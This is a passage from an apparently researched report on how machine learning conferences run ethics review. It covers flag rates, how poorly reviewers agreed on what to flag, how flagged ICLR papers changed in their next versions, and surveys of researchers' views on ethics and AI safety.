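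The language conferences flagged more papers. At NAACL in 2021, reviewers flagged 156 papers across three tracks, about 8% of submissions. The chairs of NAACL's ethics committee removed the flags that looked spurious and sent 113 papers to two ethics reviewers each, neither of them from the authors' country. For the 30 papers that still had a chance of acceptance, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 unconditionally, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four. In a separate report, NAACL's program chairs counted seven conditional acceptances, of which six were published and one was rejected. The two reports may cover different tracks, so the difference does not prove that the program chairs overruled the ethics committee.

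The best sign that an ethics verdict affected what happened to a paper comes from ACL's 2024 record. Authors in the ACL family first have a paper reviewed and then decide whether to commit it to a particular conference. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) lists 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review. Authors went on to commit 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues, but only eight of the 30 or so with major issues or a recommendation to reject. Papers with serious ethical problems may also have had worse technical reviews, and some authors may have taken theirs to another conference, but the difference is large. The verdict did not bind the conference, which accepted three of the seven committed papers with major issues after hearing from the authors and the senior area chairs.

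The table gives the conferences' own figures, except for ICLR 2022 and 2026, which come from Nishi and colleagues. A dash means the accounts described here give no figure.

| Conference | Flagged papers | Share of submissions | Conditional acceptances | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 with strong technical reviews | – | 7 | 4 |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 2.9% | 8 | 1 |
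| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 7.9% | 7 | 1, after conditional acceptance |
| ICLR 2022 | 107 | – | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 500 or 474 | 4.6% or 4.4% | – | – |
| ICLR 2023 | 190 | – | 5 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 | 3.8% | – | – |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 958 | 5.5% | – | – |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | – | – | – |
| ICLR 2026 | 1,100 | – | – | – |

NeurIPS published two sets of counts for its 2022 conference. Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the dataset track. A year later, the next chairs reported 362 and 112 for the same conference, in a table marked "preliminary", and did not explain the difference. The 112 equals the 81 flagged dataset papers plus the 31 confirmed cases, so someone may have counted the confirmed cases twice.

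Conferences also differ widely in how many ethics reviewers they have for their size. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026, or one for every 440 papers. NeurIPS had one for every 34 in 2025. If ICML's reviewers flagged papers as often as NeurIPS reviewers did in 2024, each ethics reviewer would have about 24 papers to read, while NeurIPS asks for at most five. ICML therefore probably sends far fewer papers to ethics review, regardless of what their authors have done.

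### What the flags were about

At NeurIPS in 2021, the most common reasons for a flag were harmful applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47), followed by discrimination (34). Bengio and colleagues list typical cases: software that generates realistic faces, face recognition for surveillance, attacks on a working system whose operator had not been warned, and apparent mistreatment of crowdworkers by researchers.

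The integrity flags were partly a mistake, because the form gave plagiarism as an example of an ethical issue although it was a matter for the program chairs. Conferences use "ethics" loosely elsewhere too. ICLR's report on its 2024 "Code of Ethics cases" is about plagiarism, duplicate submissions and collusion between authors and reviewers. A count of ethics flags therefore includes some flags for ordinary cheating, which has little to do with the harms that Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to consider in 2018.

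The 2021 form had no category for accidents or loss of control over capable systems. These records come closest to AI safety in that sense at ACL in 2024, where attacks on large language models were one of three prominent themes. The ethics chairs recommended that researchers tell a company about a vulnerability and give it a chance to fix the problem before they publish. Researchers can still follow this procedure after their experiments are over. Another theme was the use of data in ways that violated the terms of its release, such as sending restricted medical records to a commercial chatbot.

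Conferences sometimes lacked the expertise to judge legal questions. At NeurIPS in 2021, 92 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and only 13 in legal compliance, though reviewers had flagged almost as many papers for legal reasons (28) as for discrimination. NAACL's program chairs admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge whether authors had complied with websites' terms of service, and thought universities' legal departments should check this instead.

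### Whether reviewers agreed on what to flag

An experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 tested how much an ethics flag depended on who reviewed the paper. The program chairs picked a tenth of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* covers the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews went out. One set of committees flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

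| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 |
| First committee did not | 19 | 840 |

The committees agreed on 843 of the 882 papers, or 95.6%. That sounds excellent, but they would have agreed almost as often if they had flagged papers by lottery, because nearly every paper had no flag. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

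kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The first committees flagged 2.6% of papers and the second 2.5%. If they had done so independently, about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 / 882) would have been flagged by both and about 95.0% of all papers by neither, for a chance agreement of 95.03%. The actual agreement was 95.58%, so kappa is (95.58 − 95.03) / (100 − 95.03), or about 0.11.

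This agreement is very low. The same correction for chance gives about 0.35 for the committees' decisions to accept or reject, which researchers already complain are arbitrary. Kappa does tend to be low when the thing being judged is rare, and the estimate is rough because the committees flagged only three papers in common. They still agreed more often than chance would predict. Random flagging would produce three or more matches only about one time in fifty, and a paper flagged by one committee was about five times as likely as an average paper to be flagged by the other. But the other committee missed it seven times out of eight, so a doubtful paper had a good chance of avoiding ethics review altogether.

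Individual reviewers were just as inconsistent. For 97% of the flagged papers across the whole conference, only one reviewer raised a flag. Nishi and colleagues read 25 ICLR review histories in full and found the same pattern. In most, one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the rest discussed technical matters.

The ethics reviewers agreed with one another much more often. Of the 202 papers that two of them reviewed, both saw no issue in about 35%, both saw an issue in about 39%, and they split on the remaining 26%. Those shares imply a kappa of about 0.5, although the two reviewers could discuss the paper, which may have increased their agreement. They split more often, in about 35% of cases, on whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. In at least a sixth of the papers, both reviewers reported no ethical issue, yet at least one reported that the authors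 had failed to acknowledge one, so some reviewers must have found the form confusing.

Most of the problems arose at the first step, when technical reviewers with little guidance decided which papers the ethics reviewers would see. They flagged some papers for badly presented results and missed others that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices. The chairs found those missed papers late in the process by searching submissions for keywords. In 2022 the chairs also had to read 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without giving a reason, and found no apparent issue in 103 of them.

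Unreliable flags also make it hard to interpret how flagged papers fared. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers and 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often (29% against 20%). The chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, so ethical objections could explain only a little of these differences. Some reviewers may have given lower scores to papers that worried them, but others flagged papers they already disliked. Weak papers may also be careless about consent or documentation.

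### Whether fewer flags meant better conduct

The flagging form changed in 2023, which casts doubt on the chairs' inference that a falling flag rate showed researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The other figures weaken that inference further.

The 2022 baseline is uncertain. The chairs were especially encouraged by the dataset track, where flags fell from 112 to 107 while submissions more than doubled. If Luccioni and colleagues' count of 81 for 2022 is right, flags in that track rose. The rate of flags per submission still fell, from about 18% to 11%, which gives the chairs some support. They have less support in the main track, where the rate rose on Luccioni and colleagues' counts too, from 3.0% to 3.2%, if unfounded flags from 2022 are excluded.

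The same post reports large increases in particular concerns. Flags for discrimination and bias rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, and the chairs say the rate nearly tripled. However, they appear to have divided the 2023 figures by 362, the number of papers flagged in 2022, instead of 395, the number flagged in 2023. The post gives the share of flagged papers with this concern as 33.7%, but the correct share is 31%, still far above the previous year's 13%. Reviewers in 2023 also had to name at least one area and could name several, so nearly every category was bound to grow. Anyone who took these numbers at face value would conclude that papers had become more biased, which is hard to reconcile with the chairs' conclusion.

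Then the overall rate rose to 5.48% in 2024. By the reasoning of 2023, researchers had begun to take ethics much less seriously within a year. It is more likely that flag rates mostly follow what reviewers are looking for and how the form asks about it. NAACL's reviewers flagged papers almost three times as often as those at NeurIPS in the same year, after the conference had asked them to consider a list of ethics questions for every paper. (Language papers may also raise more of these questions, since many use people's posts or paid annotators.)

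Even if the form stayed the same, changes in the flag rate would be hard to interpret. The rate falls if authors become more careful and rises if reviewers become more alert, and both would presumably happen in a community that took ethics more seriously. A conference could separate the two effects by asking one panel to read a random sample of papers from several years, without telling them which year each paper came from.

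### What ethics reviewers asked for

Ethics reviewers asked mainly for changes to the text. Liu and colleagues read all 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers asked for additions in 64 reviews (67%), such as a discussion of misuse or details of how human subjects had been treated, and for removals in only six (6%). In about half of the reviews, they asked for an ethical issue to be named or discussed more fully, and in 26 (27%) they asked for some step towards reducing harm.

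Even that 27% includes many requests for text. One ethics reviewer would have preferred a paper demonstrating a privacy attack to include a defence, but would accept a better discussion of possible defences. Another told authors that they did not have to "fix" two concerns, only explain how these affected the value of their model. Requests for removal were sometimes more demanding. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether a person was attractive, and another asked authors to replace a withdrawn image dataset, which they agreed to do. A third suggested only a change of wording, deleting the genders from an example about dating.

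Ethics reviewers also excused some authors because a whole field shared the problem. In 14 of the 96 reviews, they described an issue as part of a wider one. One reviewer argued that the use of two questionable but established image datasets "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Authors had made a similar argument in their impact statements. Because ethics reviewers assess one paper at a time, neither they nor the authors had an obvious way to deal with a problem common to hundreds of papers.

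Ethics reviewers saw papers only after the research was done, which limited what they could reasonably ask for. Authors can add a paragraph in a week, but they cannot retroactively obtain consent from people whose data they have already collected. NAACL's program chairs concluded from experience that a conference was the wrong place to settle such questions, and that institutional review boards should consider them when researchers design a study.

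### The case for review as education

The organisers' main defence is that they did not set out to stop papers. NAACL's ethics chairs thought a punitive process would be counterproductive, and preferred to ask how the field could improve. NeurIPS told prospective ethics reviewers in 2026 that papers were rarely rejected for gross violations, and that researchers whose papers were rejected had received substantial guidance and an invitation to resubmit. On this view, a low number of rejections does not mean ethics review has failed, because a researcher who learns from a review to document consent may do so in every later project.

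The replies give this defence some support. In the public reviews from 2021, authors answered 56 of the 96 ethics reviews, and whenever they responded to a suggestion, they were willing to adopt at least part of it. One team said they were "in complete agreement" about the dangers of copying a model by querying it, and promised to discuss how to prevent such attacks. Authors also defended their work by pointing to its benefits (15 replies), stressing the limited uses of their method (12) or correcting the reviewer (11), but few seem to have dismissed the ethics review itself.

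Most of these authors had successful papers, though. The sample included every accepted paper that went through ethics review, but the reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. Across all flagged papers in the main track, authors replied to only 140 of 452 ethics reviews (31%). If the two sources counted replies in the same way, authors answered about 24% of the reviews that Liu and colleagues could not see. That makes sense, because authors who knew their scores were poor had little reason to spend the discussion period on ethics. But it is a problem for the educational aim, because NeurIPS had recruited extra ethics reviewers specifically so that authors with weak papers would benefit too.

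Authors who replied also had a strong incentive to agree, because the area chair would read the exchange before making a recommendation. Unless their paper was one of the eight accepted conditionally, they could promise a change in August and leave it out of the final version without consequences for that paper. No one at the conference tracked the papers it rejected. At ICLR, at least, most such papers later appeared with no change to the flagged methods or procedures.

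## Flagged papers followed into their next version

Once a conference rejects a flagged paper, its reviewers can no longer require changes, and the authors can submit it elsewhere. Nishi and colleagues used this to test whether ethics flags change research, by comparing flagged ICLR submissions with the versions that the same authors later made public. They could not have done this at NeurIPS or ICML, which publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

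### From 47,893 submissions to 446 pairs

The team collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498 submissions. Their copy of the 2021 records has no public flags, so the flags begin in 2022. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

The team then looked for later versions in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. Authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors between submissions, so the team searched for variants of the title together with surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The search produced 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read each pair by hand, and accepted 446 as the same project.

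For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and chose one of five labels. They called a change "rhetorical" if it affected only the wording, and recorded changes to procedures and to methods separately.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
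| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |
| Total | 446 | 100% |

In 370 of the 446 pairs (83.0%), the authors left the flagged part of the research unchanged. In the other 76 (17.0%), they changed a procedure, a method or both. Some added safety evaluations, checks for leakage or new annotation procedures. Others introduced consent or review by an institutional board, removed identifying details from data, or changed who could obtain the data. The work involved ranges from an afternoon to delete names from a file to possibly months for a new annotation process. Nishi and colleagues do not report how many of the 76 pairs had each kind of change.

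The labels depend on judgement. Four people did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been hard to label. For example, if a later version mentions review board approval for the first time, the authors may have obtained it because of the flag or had it all along.

The "no observable change" group could also be inflated because some public versions may have been written before the review, too early to respond to the flag. Machine learning researchers often post a preprint at about the time they submit a paper. Nishi and colleagues used publication year to rank candidates, but do not describe checking that each public version was written after the review.

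### What authors conceded, and what they kept

The team read the complete review histories of 25 papers to find out why authors did or did not change their work. They chose 11 with apparent changes to the research, eight with none, and six in which the relevant practice was already in place before the flag. Because they picked the cases for variety, the proportions do not show how common each outcome is among flagged papers.

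Authors in these histories often replied to the ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but some of the concessions were missing from the later version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since authors have a reason to agree only while reviewers can still raise their scores, and the next conference's reviewers may never notice the problem. This explanation is plausible, but they do not say how many of the 25 authors dropped a concession. Dropping one is not necessarily a sign of bad faith either, because an author who offered a change to get a paper into ICLR may reasonably feel released from the offer if ICLR rejects the paper.

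Authors also drop promises that have nothing to do with ethics. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) used language models to extract 84,739 promises from author replies at ICLR 2025 and check them against the final papers. Authors had not kept about 24% of them. Promised discussions of limitations or broader impacts made up about a sixth of the broken promises, although they are among the easiest to keep. The 24% is uncertain, because the models matched human judgements only about three times in four. The sample of 7,192 papers is also nearly twice the number that ICLR accepted that year, so it probably includes papers that never had a final version. Still, if authors break many promises even when a paper is accepted, they are unlikely to keep ethical concessions more often when a paper is rejected.

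Some authors never accepted the criticism. Several described it as a disagreement about the conventions of their discipline, or said the reviewer lacked the necessary background. Authors who wanted a better result next time also had reason to deal with the technical complaints first. In at least one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who had not flagged it gave it a 4 or 5.

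The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three accepted. The first described the later version as "mostly similar" to the original, with an extra table and more metrics, and thought peer review mainly filtered out papers. The third, who compared review to a coin flip, had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

The second interviewee is harder to classify. This researcher cut the part that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Recruiting that many people is a substantial change of method, but the researcher regarded the main criticism as "really about my presentation" and described peer review as an editorial process. Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors adapt a paper to get it published without accepting the criticism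 as a reason to redirect the research. All three interviews fit that conclusion, but three interviews with people who chose to reply are not enough to tell how common the attitude is.

### What the 17% supports

If the 446 pairs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a change in procedures or methods would run from about 14% to 21%. They are not a random sample, however. They are the papers that reappeared in public and that the team could recognise. The remaining 1,411 could have gone in any direction, which makes the possible range for all 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers far wider:

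- If no author of an unmatched paper changed or abandoned the research because of the flag, the share is at most 76 / 1,857 = 4%.
- If every one of them did, the share could be as high as (76 + 1,411) / 1,857 = 80%.

Even the 4% figure holds only if flags caused all 76 observed changes. If authors made those changes for other reasons, the true figure could be close to zero.

Flags probably did not cause most of the disappearances, because rejected papers often disappear anyway. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) searched later records for 24,900 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2017 and 2025 and did not find 71.2% of them. The figure for the 1,857 flagged papers is 76.0%, which, taken at face value, means about 90 extra disappearances.

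Even that gap may have nothing to do with ethics. The flagged group includes many papers from 2026, whose authors had less than a year to publish a new version. Huang's figure is also doubtful. The same paper reports catalogue records for 27,843 of 36,113 submissions. ICLR had accepted only 11,213 of the submissions, so at least two thirds of the rejected papers must have had a record of some kind. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence found 54% (680 of 1,264) of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014. The share of papers that seem to disappear evidently depends on how and when one searches. These comparisons make a figure near 80% implausible, but they don't show how many authors gave up because of a flag. The most thoroughly redesigned projects would also have been the hardest to match, so the 17% may miss some of the largest changes.

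The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Some of the 76 changes would have happened without a flag, because researchers improve their projects between submissions, and a technical reviewer might ask for the same new evaluation as an ethics-minded one. A comparison group should be possible to find. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* showed that reviewers flag papers inconsistently, so many papers with similar problems must have escaped a flag by luck. If 15% of those papers changed in the same ways, flags would account for very little of the change.

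Research on ordinary peer review suggests that authors are generally more willing to change the text than the analysis. *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (Stephen, 2022) compared 40 preprints with the versions later published in journals on public health, psychology and research integrity. Authors changed the manuscript in response to 94% of requests to reword something and 97% of requests to discuss limitations, but only 37% (16 of 43) of requests for different or additional analyses. Teplitskiy's dissertation, *Judgments of Scientific Quality and Their Effects on Published Knowledge* (2016), similarly found that review of quantitative sociology papers mainly changed the theoretical framing and left the data analysis fairly stable. The authors in Stephen's sample still needed the journal's approval, unlike those whom ICLR had rejected. A low rate of change after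 an ethics flag may therefore reflect how researchers treat reviews in general more than how they regard ethics.

Some flags were also mistaken, and the research was right to stay as it was. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for the language conferences' shared review system, describes common kinds of false flags. If about 35% of the 446 flags were unfounded, as the NeurIPS ethics reviewers' 2021 verdicts suggest, and none of those authors changed anything, the rate of change among well-founded flags would be 76 out of 290, or 26%.

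Not every valid flag called for a change to the research, since a paper may need only a better discussion of misuse. Nishi and colleagues recorded whether authors changed the research, regardless of what the reviewer had requested. If rhetorical changes count, 229 of the 446 papers (51%) changed in some relevant way. The process did reasonably well if its purpose was to improve papers, but poorly if it was to redirect research.

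The sample also leaves out the other 641 flagged submissions, which were presumably accepted. They include the few papers whose acceptance depended on changes, over which ICLR had the most power. Many of the rejected papers probably never received a full ethics review, because ICLR gave priority to papers with better scores, at least in 2023. Their authors might have seen only one reviewer's comment. The 17% therefore measures the response to a flag, a weaker intervention than a review by an ethics specialist.

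The most recent year, which accounted for 1,100 of the 2,498 flags, was also unusual. According to ICLR (2026), someone released the identities of many authors and reviewers midway through the discussion period. The organisers froze the discussion and reset every score to its value before the rebuttal, so authors who had already persuaded a reviewer to raise a score lost the increase. Some reviewers had also had language models write their reviews, and authors may have taken flags in those reviews less seriously.

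Nishi and colleagues expect the same pattern at NeurIPS and ICML, where the cycle of review, rebuttal and decision is similar. The rate could be lower there, because the reviews of most rejected papers stay private and a flag does less lasting damage to an author's reputation. It could be higher at NeurIPS if advice from specialist reviewers is more persuasive than a ticked box.

### Another comparison of versions

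No other study seems to have followed flagged papers from one conference to the next. The closest is *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), an experiment in which NeurIPS authors could ask a language model to criticise their paper checklists before submitting.

Authors ran 40 papers through the assistant more than once. They changed the justification for at least one answer in 39 of these papers and changed an answer itself in 22. More than half of the changed justifications became at least twice as long. Three authors changed their answer on societal impact from "not applicable" to "yes", perhaps because the feedback made them think of a consequence they had missed. There was no control group, and the authors were volunteers motivated enough to use the assistant again.

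Most of these revisions were to the checklist. When 35 authors described the changes they planned, 14 mentioned fuller justifications and six mentioned more detail about experiments, datasets or computing. The researchers also had a second language model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, partly because the model invented details such as a description of the hardware. An automated check of only the authors' answers would therefore give higher scores for the kind of rhetorical change that Nishi and colleagues found to be common.

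### Proposals for making flags count

Nishi and colleagues mainly propose that a flag should follow a paper to its next conference. Authors would confidentially disclose the category of the earlier flag and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess it. The technical reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the earlier conference's name.

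The secrecy is there for a good reason. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh and colleagues found that novice reviewers are biased against papers they know another conference has rejected. In the survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoided conferences that publish rejected papers and their reviews, and more than half of those mentioned this bias. The proposal addresses much of this concern, although an area chair might still guess a paper's history if it arrives with an ethics review that nobody at the conference requested.

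Conferences have required similar disclosures before. NeurIPS required authors to declare earlier rejections, and in 2020 IJCAI, another large AI conference, went further by requiring them to attach the full reviews. But a conference could verify that a paper had not been flagged only if the previous venue published or shared its reviews, so most of the burden would fall on honest authors. Mistaken flags would also carry over, and one careless reviewer could create extra work for several conferences. Carrying over only the flags that an ethics specialist had confirmed would avoid most of that extra work, but it would also leave out many rejected papers that no specialist had read.

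Nishi and colleagues also suggest requiring authors to submit their plans for ethics review before they can submit a full paper. This would address the timing problem most directly, because feedback would arrive while authors could still change the data or the experiments. Other fields have some experience with this approach. But ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and reviewers would have to read at least that many plans, including some for projects that never became papers. Machine learning projects also change quickly, so the finished study might differ from the one described in the plan. Limiting the requirement to projects that collect data about people or build something plainly dangerous would reduce the number of plans to review, but someone would have to decide which projects qualified.

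Finally, they suggest matching papers with reviewers who know the subject. The first interviewee had discounted a reviewer for objecting to text that was no longer in the paper, and the second thought that computer scientists had focused on one aspect and missed the larger picture. Better matching might make criticism more credible to authors like these. The evidence for this is slight, however, because authors commonly think that a critical reviewer has misunderstood them. Specialists may also be more forgiving of their own field's habits, as some NeurIPS ethics reviewers were about questionable datasets. Language conferences already use an easier measure. ACL Rolling Review requires reviewers to justify each flag, so authors at least know what to fix.

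## What researchers say about their own practice

Comparing two versions of a paper can show what its authors changed but not why, so Nishi and colleagues interviewed three authors. Other teams have questioned far more researchers about ethics and safety, but the largest surveys, with thousands of respondents, collected almost entirely opinions. The studies in which people reported what they had done had between 20 and 50 participants each.

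### Writing the first impact statements

The compulsory statements of 2020 prompted one of the earliest surveys, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020). It received 50 anonymous responses online, 37 from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Abuhamad and Rheault advertised the survey on mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so it has no response rate, and they did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general.

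Of the 37 submitters, 31 (84%) wrote the statement without help from anyone but their co-authors. Most spent less than two hours on it, and almost half said it was not challenging. More than three quarters believed the conference had not considered the statements at all. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them, though 43% were confident their own statement met the requirement.

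Authors who expected nobody to use their statements had little reason to spend a day on them, and they had judged the situation fairly well. NeurIPS had promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, and most respondents who spent under an hour on theirs had papers accepted. Their success also suggests that the sample was unusual, since NeurIPS accepted only about a fifth of submissions in 2020. Either the survey reached a successful group or many of these respondents had submitted several papers.

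Some respondents saw the requirement as a "bureaucratic constraint", and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued it because it made researchers reflect. One respondent expected the statements to "become pro forma with time", since authors could look to earlier papers for inspiration. ICML later supplied stock text for the statements.

These comments don't reliably show how common each view was, because people with strong feelings are the most likely to fill in a feedback form. The answers about time are more trustworthy because they concern a specific, recent task, and anyone who wanted to look conscientious would have exaggerated the hours. Abuhamad and Rheault do not report whether any author changed their research because of writing the statement.

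### Why concern rarely becomes practice

For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of whom worked mainly in AI, at ten North American universities. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

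That all 20 agreed is weak evidence of concern, because few people would tell an interviewer that consequences don't matter. Do and colleagues tried to reduce this social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, by explaining that the topic was new to computer science and by asking about habits in people's laboratories as well as their own. But their recruitment email had already described the aim of helping researchers anticipate consequences, so people who thought that was a waste of time had reason to decline. Participants' admissions that they had not acted are more believable, because they make the speaker look worse.

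The participants thought about consequences when a form required it, such as a grant application, a review board application or a conference's ethics statement. So conference rules probably prompt some reflection. But one doctoral student pointed out that authors may think about these issues only while writing, not while designing the study.

Lack of time was one explanation for not considering unintended consequences. Universities reward publications, and participants saw anything that delayed a paper as a drawback. A student working on language said that projects had to resolve technical problems but never had to address unintended consequences. Participants also had no method for identifying them, and none had used the brainstorming tools that other researchers have designed for this purpose.

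Several participants relied on institutional review boards to catch problems, but the American federal rule that governs the boards excludes effects on society at large from their review. Others thought that research meant to benefit society was unlikely to do harm, or that their work was too preliminary for anyone to misuse. None of those who called their work preliminary could say at what stage they would need to start worrying.

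Researchers in companies have less reason to think their work is far from being used, but many also leave its potential harms to someone else. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023. Many thought product teams should deal with harm, since those teams decide how to use the research. But product teams did not always wait for the research to be written up, and one researcher published a paper on the limitations of some AI models after colleagues had built the models into new features.

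Sixteen of the 25 researchers said they began to consider the broader impact statement only when the paper deadline was close, as Nanayakkara and colleagues had inferred from the wording of the 2020 statements. Some blamed the conferences for giving too little guidance. One objected that any compulsory content took away independence, and another said colleagues would treat the rules as checklists until the community took downstream impact as seriously as other research problems.

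All but two of the 25 researchers interviewed confused the social impact of their research with research integrity or the protection of research participants. One, when asked how their team had assessed possible harm to society, described protecting participants' privacy. A researcher who answers "yes" to a survey question about considering social impact may therefore mean only that they obtained participants' consent.

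Better questions helped some researchers. Two of them, one in computational biology and one in virtual reality, first said they didn't need to assess their work because government or company lawyers would stop malicious users. When they worked through a draft assessment form with the interviewer, both identified ways people could misuse their research by accident. This is a small piece of evidence that a well-designed form can help researchers notice risks they hadn't considered, although neither changed their research.

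### What researchers want for the field

The best evidence on opinion over time comes from AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI and surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the team emailed people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR or three other leading venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. The team offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague about the content, both of which should have brought in people with no special interest in risk. They also checked whether who chose to respond had biased the results, and found no large bias.

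Of the 1,329 people who answered a question on safety research, 70% thought society should give it more priority than it does now. That share rose between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but only slightly after that. The first conference rules and large advances in language models both came between 2016 and 2022, and three surveys are far too few to separate their effects.

The wording also makes the trend hard to interpret, because respondents rate priority relative to the current level. If the field does more safety research and the share who want more stays at 70%, researchers now want more of it in total than before. A falling share could mean that researchers had lost interest or had got what they wanted. Since the question is about what society should do, a respondent can also answer "much more" and expect other people to do the work.

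The definition of safety was broad here too. It covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making models interpretable to studying long-term threats to human existence. Some respondents also saw an example about measuring and reducing bias, but their answers did not differ significantly.

The same survey also asked about the alignment problem, which it described as the danger that an advanced AI system gives you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Just over half of respondents (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These views are compatible, since 57% also thought it harder than other problems, and some may have thought it too early to make progress. So the 70% figure does not show that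 researchers are inclined to change topics themselves.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey from University College London in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them to put a probability on human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such questions themselves promote the idea of an existential threat. In summer 2024, the London team instead asked researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to.

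Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the world. The team were surprised by so much support for accountability. However, the statement doesn't specify who counts as a creator, so a university researcher could agree with it while thinking of companies, and a company researcher while thinking of the product team. Nearly a quarter of the open answers mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which are all things that users do.

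Self-selection is also a larger problem in this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the questionnaire, but the final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

### Projects that researchers changed or dropped

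In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed language researchers about their attitudes to dual use and the precautions they take against it. They define dual use as the deliberate reuse of research for harm. The open online survey ran from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed it, and most of the others stopped during the opening questions about their background. Among those who finished, 77% said dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always.

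They also asked what respondents did to prevent misuse of their own work, and 31.8% said they did nothing. Others wrote ethics statements, described limitations or restricted access to what they had made. The share who do nothing could well be higher in the whole field, since people who completed a 23-question survey on misuse were probably more concerned about it than most.

The most common precaution, reported by 22.7%, was to choose tasks that seemed hard to misuse. One respondent described picking "niche tasks which (hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Of the four levels of change, this is a change of agenda, which few other surveys of researchers report. But with 48 respondents, that is at most about ten people. These respondents did not explain how they recognised a safe task, and some may have chosen their topic for other reasons and noticed later that it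 was harmless. Kaffee and colleagues do not connect these choices with any conference's rules.

The interviews by Do and colleagues have more detail about particular projects. Eighteen of the 20 participants had seen their research produce unintended consequences, and 13 described an effect on their later decisions. Five consulted experts, three adjusted a current project, three found a new research direction, and three ended a project or gave up an idea. (One person both consulted experts and ended a project.)

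Some researchers drop work because of possible harm. The three who reported this worked on augmented and virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces, and fabrication and sensing, and none was among the nine who worked mainly in AI. The researcher in augmented and virtual reality changed topics after Reddit commenters raised a problem she had not considered. A doctoral student in the fabrication group recalled that an adviser had turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. Neither story involves a conference requirement, and the adviser rejected the idea before there was a paper to review.

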